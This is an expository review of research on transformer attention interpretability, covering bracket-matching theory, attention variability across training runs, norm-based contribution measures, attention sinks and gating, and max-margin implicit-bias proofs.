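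The task is to continue a string of nested brackets of several types, where "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not. The network reads the string so far and predicts the next bracket. A closing bracket must match the type of the most recent unclosed bracket. A program would keep the unclosed brackets in a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when it is closed. The corresponding attention pattern would focus on the last unclosed bracket, and earlier researchers had constructed such a pattern by hand and observed it in trained networks.

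Wen, Liu and colleagues analysed Transformers with two layers. They assumed that the first layer gives each bracket $x$ a vector $e_x$ that depends only on its type and nesting depth, which is all the information the task requires. In the second layer, a closing bracket $y$ at the end of the string gives each earlier bracket $x$ the score

$$s(x,y)=e_x^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,e_y,$$

where $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are the matrices that produce keys and queries. For every matched pair of brackets, and any two closing brackets $y$ and $y'$ that leave something unclosed, the scores must satisfy

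$$(e_{\text{open}}-e_{\text{close}})^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,(e_y-e_{y'})=0.$$

This is the balance condition. $y$ may score an opening bracket higher or lower than its partner, but the difference between the two scores must be the same for every closing bracket used as the query. The condition doesn't require the last unclosed bracket to receive a high score.

### Why inserting matched brackets forces the condition

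Take a string that ends in $y$ and insert $\beta$ copies of a matched pair somewhere before the end. The correct next bracket stays the same, because matched pairs have no bearing on what remains open. But each inserted pair adds something to the attention layer's sum. Write $u_x=\exp(s(x,y))\,W_V e_x$ for the contribution of bracket $x$, where $W_V$ produces the value vectors, and $v$ for the sum over the original string. The next step of the network, layer normalisation, removes each vector's mean and rescales it to length one. Leaving out the mean, the result is

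$$\frac{v+\beta\,(u_{\text{open}}+u_{\text{close}})}{\lVert v+\beta\,(u_{\text{open}}+u_{\text{close}})\rVert}.$$

As a made-up example, suppose $v$ is (1, 0) if the last unclosed bracket is square and (−1, 0) if it is round, and each inserted pair adds (0, 0.1). After ten pairs, the rescaled vectors are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which are easy to tell apart. After a thousand pairs, they are about (0.01, 1) and (−0.01, 1). As $\beta$ grows, they approach the same vector, so the outputs of any continuous function applied to them approach the same value.

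A network that predicts perfectly at every length must therefore have $u_{\text{open}}+u_{\text{close}}=0$. The value vectors of the two partners have to point in opposite directions, and the scores have to satisfy

$$s(\text{open},y)-s(\text{close},y)=\ln\frac{\lVert W_Ve_{\text{close}}\rVert}{\lVert W_Ve_{\text{open}}\rVert}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $y$, so the difference is the same for every $y$, which is the balance condition. (The proof also assumes that every opening bracket contributes something to the sum.)

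Conversely, if the scores satisfy the condition and the first-layer vectors are linearly independent, Wen, Liu and colleagues construct a value matrix and a six-layer feed-forward network that complete a perfect solution.

They also prove a version for strings of a fixed length $N$, in which the net contribution of a matched pair must shrink in proportion to $1/N$. With two bracket types, a nesting depth of up to four and equal chances of opening and closing, the shortest length this version covers is 33, and the loss must be below about $10^{-40}$. No ordinary training run reaches a loss that small, so we can learn little from the theorem about real networks.

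### Solving the task with uniform attention

If $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are zero, all scores are equal, so the balance condition holds automatically and the attention layer takes a plain average. For the string "([]", the value vectors of "[" and "]" cancel, leaving only the vector for "(" divided by the number of positions. Layer normalisation restores its length, and the feed-forward network can then determine that the next closing bracket must be ")". If several brackets are unclosed, each has its own direction in the sum, and the feed-forward network identifies the deepest.

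The first layer can also use uniform attention, because the depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. This requires a special token at the start of the string, because without one, a string and the same string repeated would have identical averages. When Wen, Liu and colleagues trained networks with uniform attention, accuracy exceeded 99 per cent.

A heatmap of such a network is the same shade everywhere, even though some tokens affect the answer more than others. Removing "[]" from "([]" would leave the correct closing bracket unchanged, while replacing "(" with "[" would change it. This difference comes entirely from the value vectors. The result is stronger than finding that a classifier loses little accuracy under uniform weights, because the bracket task requires combining information from other positions.

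### Forty random starts

The theorem shows that unreadable solutions exist, but training might still tend to produce readable ones. To test this, Wen, Liu and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head per layer and a width of 50, starting from 40 sets of random parameters. The strings had two bracket types, up to four levels of nesting and fewer than 28 brackets. All the networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97 per cent accuracy.

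They measured the difference between two attention grids $A_1$ and $A_2$ by summing the squared differences between their entries, $\lVert A_1-A_2\rVert_F^2$. On the string "]](((())))", the average difference between networks was 2.20 when the networks received position information and 2.27 when they did not. Random grids differed by 2.85. Most of the trained patterns did not look like a stack.

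The random figure is only a rough baseline, because random grids spread their attention thinly, which makes them fairly similar to each other. Two grids that each focus on single but different tokens can differ far more. In further tests on 19-bracket strings, random grids differed by 3.33, while trained grids differed by at most 0.23 in the first layer, by 5 to 9 in the second, and by about 24 to 26 in the third layer of deeper networks. The largest possible difference is a little under 40, so the third layers of two networks often attended to quite different brackets.

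When Wen, Liu and colleagues replaced the first layer with fixed vectors for type and depth, the average difference fell from about 2.2 to 0.24. Their theorem covers this setting and permits a vast range of attention patterns, yet 40 training runs produced nearly the same one. Changing the learning rate or the choice of vectors still changed the pattern. So a proof that many different patterns would work doesn't show that training is likely to produce them.

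The fall to 0.24 also does not show that fewer parameters mean less variation, because the constraint restricted what the first layer could compute rather than the size of the network. The variation may not require surplus parameters, because a network of this kind has roughly 30,000 parameters, while there are about 2.2 billion valid strings of 26 brackets alone.

The networks were much less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets than on short ones, and those that violated the balance condition more tended to do worse on these longer strings. Some of the variety among attention patterns may therefore come from imperfect solutions. An extra training objective, which penalised changes in the output when nested pairs were placed before the string, reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings.

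### A random network that contains every smaller one

The other main theorem of Wen, Liu and colleagues concerns trained parameters rather than attention weights. For any target Transformer of $L$ layers whose matrices are not too large, with high probability, setting some parameters to zero in a wider Transformer of $4L$ layers with random parameters can turn it into a close approximation of the target.

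The proof works because different subsets of a few random numbers have many different sums. For example, a parameter of 0.5 can be approximated from the random numbers 0.81, −0.33, 0.12 and −0.29 by keeping the first two and deleting the others, which gives 0.48. Adding more random numbers improves the approximation quickly, so the larger network needs to be only moderately wider.

About half of the network's layers are enough to imitate the target, and pruning makes the rest pass their input along almost unchanged. These spare layers can be anywhere in the network, so for any chosen matrix, two prunings can leave the same numbers in that matrix but make the whole network imitate two different targets. Anyone who inspected only that matrix couldn't tell which function the network computes.

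This shows how surplus capacity can hide a network's function from someone who looks at one part. But the surplus is relative to the target network, not the training data, and the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training would find such a pruning. It also leaves open whether inspecting several matrices together, as researchers who trace whole circuits try to do, would reveal the function.

### Do larger models have the same freedom?

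Wen, Liu and colleagues argue in an appendix that their conclusion also holds for larger Transformers. Their construction works at any greater width, and extra layers can pass their input along unchanged, so the set of solutions can only grow. This is correct, but training may reach only a small part of that set, as the restricted first layer showed.

The appendix discusses why Michel and colleagues' method and Voita and colleagues' method can give different impressions of which heads matter, but it has no theorem for several heads per layer. Wen, Liu and colleagues conjecture that readable heads look more important when the remaining heads can adapt to the removal of others. They also trained networks to copy bracket strings, and a one-layer network with over 90 per cent accuracy attended only to closing brackets. This pattern was easy to describe but useless for copying. The network could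 copy the strings through the connection that carries each vector past the attention layer.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about how often attention varies in language models. They trained 26 kinds of small GPT-style model, with 50 random starts for most kinds and five for the largest. For each head in one model, they used cosine similarity to find the head in the same layer of another model with the most similar attention grids. In an eight-layer model, the best matches had an average similarity of about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth.

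Similarity also fell as the prompts got longer. Part of that decline comes from the measure itself, because the first token can attend only to itself and the second only to itself and the first, so the attention grids for short prompts are bound to look alike. A training method that pulls parameters towards zero made attention more similar across runs in the deeper models, with almost no change in perplexity. This is good evidence that models can predict text about equally well with different attention patterns.

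Overparameterisation doesn't seem to be necessary for attention to vary between runs. Attention varied even in the largest models, which had 124 million parameters and trained on 9 billion tokens, or about 73 tokens per parameter.

### The effect of width alone

A direct test would vary only the model's width, but "width" can mean several things in a Transformer. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) lists the size of the vectors passed between layers, the dimensions of the keys and values, the number of heads and the size of the feed-forward layers. Changing the number of heads changes how many are surplus, and changing the value dimension changes the null space. The cleanest test would probably widen only the feed-forward layers, which adds parameters while keeping the number of heads and the value dimension fixed.

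The test would also need many random starts at each width, a fixed training set and networks with nearly equal loss. The widths should range from networks with fewer parameters than training outputs to networks with more. The learning rate should be tuned carefully, since a poor choice could itself change attention. *Tensor Programs V* describes a scaling method that kept the best learning rate stable when the feed-forward size varied by a factor of 32, so the experiment looks feasible.

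None of the studies above meets these conditions. Wen, Liu and colleagues trained a bracket network of width 200, but with a learning rate ten times lower than for the networks of width 50. Bali and colleagues compared 8 with 16 heads per layer at the same model width, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was slightly smaller with 16. However, a head in a layer of 16 has twice as many heads it could be matched with, which raises the similarity of its best match even if the patterns are no more alike.

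Duzgun and colleagues varied width alone, including in a small Transformer, but compared last-layer features rather than attention. The combined features of several networks one eighth or one sixteenth as wide reproduced the wide network's features less well than those of a second wide network did. Half-width networks came close to matching the second wide network. Width therefore affects what a network learns, but we can't conclude from these results whether it makes attention more or less variable.

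The closest existing test, *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), finds that attention grids converge as Transformers get wider. This agrees with theories that predict identical attention in sufficiently wide networks, whatever their random starting parameters. It is evidence against the idea that wider networks have more varied attention. But these networks trained on a stream of new examples rather than fitting a fixed set, and their width increased in several of the senses above at once. No one has yet tested whether surplus parameters make attention more varied when a network can fit its training data in many ways.

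## 2020 to 2025: Why a large weight can carry a small contribution

Even if every training run ended with the same attention pattern, a token with a large weight could still add very little to a head's output. A long value vector with a small weight can count for more than a short one with a large weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position $i$ as

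$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector at $j$ after the head's output matrix has transformed it. Position $j$ contributes the vector $\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$, and they measure the contribution by the length, or norm, of that vector.

Suppose "the" has a weight of 0.8 and a transformed vector of length 0.1, while "dreadful" has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2. Multiplying weight by length gives a contribution of 0.08 for "the" and 0.4 for "dreadful". A heatmap of the weights would show "the" four times as strongly as "dreadful", although "the" contributes a fifth as much.

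### Vector lengths in BERT and in translation

Kobayashi and colleagues measured both the attention weights and the lengths of the vectors they multiply in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. In an average head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths was 22 per cent of their mean, so accounting for length makes only a modest difference for most tokens. But in one head of the second layer, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

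Correcting for vector length matters most for the tokens that receive the most attention. For the separator token, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. The correlation was −0.34 for the token at the start of the input, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. Clark and colleagues had earlier found large weights on the separator and guessed that BERT attends to it when a head has nothing to contribute. The separator's short vectors support that guess. Effective attention also reduces the separator's weight, but the norm-based measure, unlike effective attention, works for texts of any length.

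BERT also reduces the contribution of common words through the length of their vectors, which an attention heatmap can't show. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while a word's attention weight was almost unrelated to its frequency (0.06).

This may help to explain a later result. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in several language models. At a distance of five tokens, attention on these tokens rose by 16 and 24 per cent in the two models for which they give figures. Yet performance did not change measurably in GPT-2 or in the smaller of two Llama models. If such tokens have short vectors in these models too, more attention to them would change little. But they did not measure the vectors,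 and they ran the Llama tests with only two random seeds.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested their measure on German-to-English translation, using sentences in which people had marked the German word that corresponds to each English one. They predicted each match by taking the German word with either the largest weight or the largest contribution. At the step where the English word enters the network, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8 per cent with weights and 25.0 per cent with contributions. At the step where the network produces the word, the rates were 47.7 and 41.4 per cent. Two dedicated alignment programs had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 per cent.

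The translation result is weaker support than the BERT measurements because agreement with human alignments is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The BERT measurements follow directly from how a head computes its output. The norm still has limits, partly because it doesn't measure direction. In the review classifier with $\theta=(1,1)$, a value vector of $(3,-3)$ has a length of 4.2 but adds nothing to the score. Two long contributions can also cancel each other, and later layers may not use what a head adds.

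### The first token as an attention sink

In language models, the mismatch between weight and contribution is clearest at the first token, which is often a special marker with no content. A token that receives much attention but contributes little content is called an attention sink.

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, even when no token has anything useful to add. In that case, putting most of the weight on a token with a short vector keeps the head's output small. Suppose one token out of a hundred scores 8 points above the others, which all have equal scores. It receives 97 per cent of the attention. If its vector has length 0.1 and the other vectors have length 1, the head's output has a length of at most 0.13, so the head adds very little.

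The reverse also holds. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that if a sink receives at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V$, then the sink's own vector satisfies

$$\lVert v_s\rVert\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}.$$

If the sink receives 90 per cent of the attention, the output is at most 0.05 and $V=1$, then the sink's vector can be no longer than 0.17. A head with near-zero output that concentrates its attention on one token must therefore have a short vector for that token.

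Sinks receive much of the attention in current models. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the first token receives an average weight of at least 0.8 in 46 per cent of the heads in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 73 per cent in the 70-billion version and 78 per cent in the 405-billion version.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) examined the vectors behind this pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. From the early layers on, the first token's hidden state was much longer than those of other tokens, but its keys and values were much shorter. The token still got high scores because its key pointed in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces this to a few early feed-forward blocks, which produce enormous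 entries in the hidden states of certain tokens. Normalisation then turns these states into almost the same vector whatever the text, so the key hardly varies and a head can learn to match it.

The weight on a sink carries little information about the text. When Gu and colleagues fed four models random tokens, between 70 and 91 per cent of the heads still gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. Sinks can also distort averages. In Dangal and Shakya's measurements, Llama gave tokens 100 positions back 3.7 times as much attention as tokens five positions back. They traced this to samples in which the token 100 positions back was the first token, and excluded that distance.

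### When sinks form in training

Gu and colleagues also trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters excluding word embeddings. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run and became more common as training continued. By the end, 18 per cent of heads gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention. Lower learning rates delayed sinks and made them rarer. Moderate weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, raised the share of heads with sinks to as much as 41 per cent, though the loss was somewhat higher.

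Gu and colleagues also reduced the training data in stages from 5 billion tokens to 50 million, keeping the number of steps fixed, and the sinks disappeared as the data shrank. This counts against a link between sinks and overparameterisation in the strict sense of having more parameters than training tokens. The model met that definition only at the bottom of the range, while large language models with hundreds of training tokens per parameter have many sinks.

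In their most informative experiment, they gave each head an extra trainable key with a value vector fixed at zero. As a result, 73 per cent of heads had a sink on the extra key and none had one on the first token, with almost no change in loss (3.72 against 3.73). When they instead fixed the extra value vector at a length of 20, only 1.5 per cent of heads used the extra key as a sink, and 26 per cent went back to the first token. So the heads needed somewhere to put attention that would add little to their output, and the first token was a convenient place.

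### Replacing softmax or adding a gate

Gu and colleagues tested whether softmax causes sinks by forcing the weights to sum to one. They replaced it with sigmoid attention, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 without that constraint. Only 0.4 per cent of heads then had a sink on the first token, measured after rescaling the weights. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, the figure rose to 30 per cent, so normalisation was responsible rather than the exponential function in softmax. In models with a billion parameters, switching from softmax to unnormalised sigmoid attention reduced the share from 45 to 2.5 per cent and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

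Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept softmax and added a gate. This work from Alibaba's Qwen team multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current token:

$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW_\theta).$$

Here $Y$ is the head's output, $X$ is the hidden state of the current token, $W_\theta$ is a trained matrix, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A gate near zero can now switch a head off, whatever its attention weights are. The table shows results for models with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for each token.

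| Gate | Attention on first token (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 6.026 |
| On each head's output, one number per dimension | 4.8 | 5.761 |
| On each head's output, one number per head | 7.3 | 5.792 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7 | 5.820 |
| On the output, ignoring the input | 36.4 | 5.917 |
| On the output, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1 | 5.900 |

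The sinks nearly vanish only if each head has its own gate, the gate depends on the current token, and it can close almost completely. A gate that can't go below 0.5 improves perplexity but leaves the sinks in place. One would expect this if sinks are a way of switching heads off.

Adding one gate per head improved perplexity more than adding extra heads did, even though the gates added 1.6 million parameters and the extra heads added 201 million, so the gain doesn't come from extra capacity. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of it to the nonlinear step that a gate introduces.

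Removing sinks made little difference at text lengths the models had trained on. On a long-context benchmark at 32,000 tokens, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ordinary one 79.5. After the context was stretched to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sinks adapt poorly to the stretching, though they have no rigorous explanation.

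### Unneeded heads or too much mixing?

One proposal is that so many heads need to be switched off because a model has more than it needs. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* argues that heads in deeper layers become redundant once the model's interpretation of the text is largely settled, and then send their attention to the first token. In Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models, removing any single head with a strong sink barely changed accuracy on MMLU. Pruning 12.5 per cent of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model by sink strength lowered its average accuracy only from 0.648 to 0.641.

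But a head that is inactive during a test can be removed without affecting the result, even if the model needs it elsewhere. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe a head in Llama 2, found by Guo and colleagues, whose removal does not change the loss on Wikipedia text but can change it on code. Barbero and colleagues studied a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token. In that head, the first token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. Neither head is surplus, although both would look idle in heatmaps from most texts.

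Likewise, the 12 per cent of heads that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could switch off do nothing on a given input, which does not mean the model could lose them permanently. Permanent removal can do more damage than accuracy scores suggest. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* reports that pruning a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B by sink strength lowered average accuracy from 0.673 to 0.631 but raised perplexity from 7.71 to 20.55.

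Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that sinks can arise without surplus heads. In the paper's task, a single head must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. If the head gave substantial weight to ordinary tokens at a position where it should output zero, its value matrix would have to map those tokens to nearly zero, and it could not then output their average at the trigger. A head that solves the task almost perfectly must therefore put nearly all its attention on the start token at every position except the trigger. Ran-Milo also constructs a head with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, that solves the task exactly without a sink.

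Barbero and colleagues offer a rival explanation, in which sinks limit how much information spreads between positions. Every layer mixes the tokens' vectors, and after many layers the vectors may become too similar to tell apart. How much a change in one token can affect another is bounded by a sum over all the paths between them through the layers, where each path contributes the product of its attention weights. Suppose a path crosses two layers with a weight of 0.3 in each, so the product is 0.09. If a sink takes 80 per cent of the attention in both layers and the other weights shrink in proportion, the product falls to $0.06\times0.06=0.0036$.

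To test this in Gemma 7B, they changed a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the other tokens' vectors. The change spread much more when they removed the start token.

Several results that seem to favour one explanation fit both. The largest Llama 3.1 model has more sinks than the smallest, but it has about 16 times as many heads and four times as many layers, and either difference could explain the increase. In a small model trained with a fixed start token, removing that token raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Both explanations predict a higher loss, because heads that lose their sink have to add content from other tokens. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) counts the success of gates as strong causal evidence that sinks switch heads off. That seems right, but a closed gate also stops mixing, so this result doesn't show why the heads need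 to be off.

Varying the length of the training texts is a better way to distinguish between the explanations. Barbero and colleagues did this with models of about 120 million parameters, each trained on 5 billion tokens, and changed nothing else. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many, though validation losses were similar. Because all the models had the same number of heads and parameters, surplus heads alone can't explain the difference, and longer texts should, if anything, give the heads more to do. Gu and colleagues also found that changing the multi-head design did not affect whether sinks emerged.

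The evidence suggests that sinks grow with context length because they limit mixing, rather than because they disable surplus heads. Limiting mixing can't fully explain sinks, though, because Ran-Milo's single-layer head needs one without any mixing across layers. In each case, a head must contribute on some inputs but not on others. Comparing models that differ only in depth would test the mixing account more directly than the Llama models do.

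### Sinks with long value vectors

Some sinks do contribute. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a continuing disagreement over whether a sink is an empty position or a place where the model stores information. Fesser and colleagues found two kinds of sink in DINOv2, a Transformer for images. In the early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as ordinary ones. In deeper layers, other sinks had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every position.

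Replacing a short sink vector with zero hardly changed the model's final image representations, while replacing it with an ordinary token's vector changed them a lot. Replacing a long sink vector with zero was disruptive, but replacing it with the corresponding vector from a different image did much less damage. The long sinks therefore make a large contribution that is mostly the same for every image. Multiplying the attention weight by the vector's length would rank such a position as important, even though we can learn little from its contribution about what the model used from a particular image.

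In an image model that Fesser and colleagues trained, adding gates reduced the number of sinks with short vectors from 0.25 per image to zero, but raised the number with long vectors from 0.09 to 3.80. Gating can therefore remove the sinks with short vectors and still leave attention concentrated on a few positions.

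## 2023 to 2025: Proofs that training directs attention to predictive tokens

Since 2023, several groups have proved that in simple networks, training can move nearly all the attention to the token that best predicts the label, whereas a head that attends to a sink gives most of its weight to a token that contributes little. Some of these proofs require far more parameters than training examples, so in this setting the extra parameters help training direct attention to the predictive tokens.

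### Implicit bias in logistic regression

The proofs adapt a result about logistic regression, a much simpler model. Suppose a classifier learns from two one-word reviews, "superb" (positive) and "dull" (negative). It stores one number per word and predicts a positive review if the number is above zero. Any positive number for "superb" and any negative number for "dull" fit both labels. No such pair is best, because doubling both numbers always makes the classifier more confident and lowers the loss.

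Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Here it makes both numbers grow in size forever, but their ratio approaches a fixed value. If "superb" starts at 3 and "dull" at 0, the classifier is already fairly confident about "superb", so that number grows slowly and "dull" catches up in size. In the long run, the two numbers have almost the same size and opposite signs. Researchers call a training method's tendency to reach one particular kind of solution, out of the many that fit the data, implicit bias.

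Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that something similar happens whenever the data are linearly separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every training example right. The direction of the parameter vector $w$ converges to that of the max-margin solution, the smallest vector that separates the two classes by a fixed gap:

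$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert\quad\text{such that}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every example } i,$$

where the label $y_i$ is 1 or −1. In the two-word example, this solution is (1, −1). Convergence is very slow, which can help explain why it pays to continue training after the classifier gets every example right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly lengthening the vector while slowly rotating it towards the max-margin direction. The direction matters because classifiers with a large margin tend to do well on new data, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains.

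### A layer that learns which token to select

*Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) found a similar bias in attention. The paper studies a pooling layer like the one in the three-word review example. Its attention scores are $q\cdot k_t$ and its output is $\sum_t\alpha_t\,\theta\cdot x_t$, where $x_t$ is the vector of token $t$. In the main theorems, training changes only the query $q$, which is the same for every text.

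For a text with label $y$, the token score is

$$\gamma_t=y\,(\theta\cdot x_t),$$

which is how strongly the token alone would push the output towards the label. (The label is the one in the training data, even if it is wrong, a case that the next section covers.) If the three-word review has a positive label, the token scores are 2 for "moving", 3 for "brilliant" and −1 for "overlong".

The output multiplied by the label is a weighted average of these token scores, so it can't exceed the highest one. The loss is therefore lowest when "brilliant" has all the attention. Softmax gives every token some weight, so no finite query achieves this, and the query can keep growing as the parameters do in logistic regression. Its preferred direction comes from another max-margin problem:

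$$\min_q\lVert q\rVert\quad\text{such that}\quad q\cdot(k_{\text{best}}-k_t)\ge 1\ \text{ for every other token } t \text{ in every text}.$$

The solution to this problem separates the best token in each text from the others, whereas logistic regression separates positive examples from negative ones. The bias comes from the exponential shape of softmax, so the results hold for many loss functions.

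In one of their examples, a single text has three tokens. The best token has the key (−0.1, 1), and the others have the keys (0, 0) and (1, 0). For the best token to score at least 1 higher than each of the others, a query $(a,b)$ must satisfy $-0.1a+b\ge1$ and $-1.1a+b\ge1$. The shortest such query is $(-0.1, 1)/1.01$, or about (−0.099, 0.990). It gives the best token 59 per cent of the attention, and a query five times as long in the same direction gives it 99 per cent. Other directions also select the best token but need a longer query for the same gap. Along (−2, 1), for example, the query needs a length of 1.86 instead of 0.995.

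Tarzanagh and colleagues first consider the query with the lowest loss among all queries up to a given length. As this limit grows, the query's direction converges to the max-margin solution, provided that each text has a single best token and some query can separate the best tokens from the rest. But gradient descent does not search all queries of a given length, and its guarantee is weaker. They prove that it converges from every starting point only when there is one training text and all its tokens except the best have the same token score.

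### Training can settle on a second-best token

If the other tokens have different scores, gradient descent can select the wrong token even with a single text. Suppose the three tokens in the example have these scores (I made up the numbers):

| Key | Token score |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 |
| (−0.1, 1) | 3 |

The shortest query that selects the token at (1, 0) by a gap of at least 1 is (1, 0). With this query, the token at (0, 0) is exactly 1 behind, and the best token is 1.1 behind. Tarzanagh and colleagues call a selected token locally optimal if its token score is higher than that of every token exactly 1 behind it. The token at (1, 0) is locally optimal because its token score is 2 and that of the token at (0, 0) is 0. The best token is excluded from this comparison because it is more than 1 behind.

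Now suppose training starts from the query (30, 0). Nearly all the attention is on the token at (1, 0), and the token at (0, 0) has about 20 times as much attention as the best token. A token's gradient through softmax is proportional to the attention it already has, so training mostly increases the gap between (1, 0) and (0, 0). The query keeps growing in roughly the same direction, and the best token gets even less attention. If training starts from (5, 0) instead, the best token has enough attention for training to find it.

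Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that training can get stuck at any locally optimal selection. Gradient descent converges to that selection's max-margin direction if the query vector starts with a large enough norm and close enough to that direction. In their plots, training also converges to the token at (1, 0) from some starting points. So even in this simple network, the token with nearly all the attention may not be the one that best predicts the label.

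### How extra dimensions help training find the best token

*Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives each text $i$ its own query vector $z_i$ and connects the selection of tokens to overparameterisation. A trained matrix $W$ gives token $t$, with vector $x_{it}$, the attention score $x_{it}^\top W z_i$. Both vectors have $d$ dimensions, so $W$ has $d^2$ parameters.

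They prove that for almost every data set of $n$ texts with $T$ tokens each, some $W$ separates the best token of every text from the rest if

$$d\ge\max(T-1,\,n).$$

This follows from linear algebra. If $d$ is at least $n$, the query vectors are normally linearly independent, so $W$ can map each of them to any vector. If $d$ is at least $T-1$, the differences between the best token and the others are normally independent too, so some vector has a dot product of 1 with each of them. A layer that meets the condition has at least $n^2$ parameters, so with two or more texts it is overparameterised in the strict sense.

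The same argument works for any choice of one token per text, including the worst one. Extra dimensions therefore make every selection possible, so training must be what directs attention to predictive tokens.

The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. IMDB has 25,000 training reviews, so meeting the condition would take 25,000 dimensions, but the base version of BERT has 768.

Extra dimensions also seem to keep training from settling on the wrong tokens. Tarzanagh and colleagues ran 500 random tests for each number of dimensions $d$, each using five texts of five tokens. The share of runs that found all the best tokens approached 100 per cent as $d$ grew. When the best tokens could be separated only by a small margin, or not at all, training tended to settle on other tokens with a larger margin.

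They offer a partial explanation. With enough dimensions, every other token tends to score exactly 1 below the best token in the max-margin solution. They prove that gradient descent then can't stop at a finite $W$. This does not rule out convergence to a wrong selection, so they add a condition under which no wrong selection is locally optimal. They conjecture that the two conditions together guarantee convergence to the best tokens.

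Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, proved convergence for many texts at once and from any starting direction. Their proof requires nearly perpendicular token vectors and, within each text, equal scores for all tokens except the best. Under these conditions, the attention weight of the best token approaches 1 exponentially fast when training uses a version of gradient descent with steps of fixed length. In their example with random data, the vectors are close enough to perpendicular if $d$ is of order $n^2T^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $n = 25{,}000$ reviews of $T = 179$ tokens, that is about $2\times10^{13}$ dimensions. They also trained $\theta$ together with $W$, under a condition they call "sufficient overparameterization", which requires $d$ to grow at least as fast as $n^4$.

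*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) proves a similar result for squared error in a small model that must find a matching token and copy from it. The model's attention converges to the true match, even though the task may also have solutions with finite parameters.

### Training keys and queries as separate matrices

Real attention layers train a key matrix $K$ and a query matrix $Q$ rather than training their product $W=KQ^\top$ directly. If $K$ and $Q$ are wide enough, this doesn't limit which attention weights the layer can compute, but it changes which solution training favours. Tarzanagh and colleagues show that training $W$ directly favours a small Frobenius norm, while training $K$ and $Q$ separately favours a small nuclear norm. Both norms depend on the singular values of $W$, which measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. The Frobenius norm is the square root of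 the sum of the squared singular values, and the nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values.

For example, suppose two matrices both separate the best tokens by the required gap:

| Singular values of $W$ | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 1.5 and 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Training $W$ directly favours the matrix in the top row, while training $K$ and $Q$ separately favours the one in the bottom row, which has rank one and so compares tokens along a single direction.

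Tarzanagh and colleagues proved this for the lowest-loss solutions within a growing norm limit, which again doesn't establish what training does. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (Sheen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proved it for gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In that proof, the product of the two matrices has the smallest nuclear norm that still lets attention separate the best token in every text.

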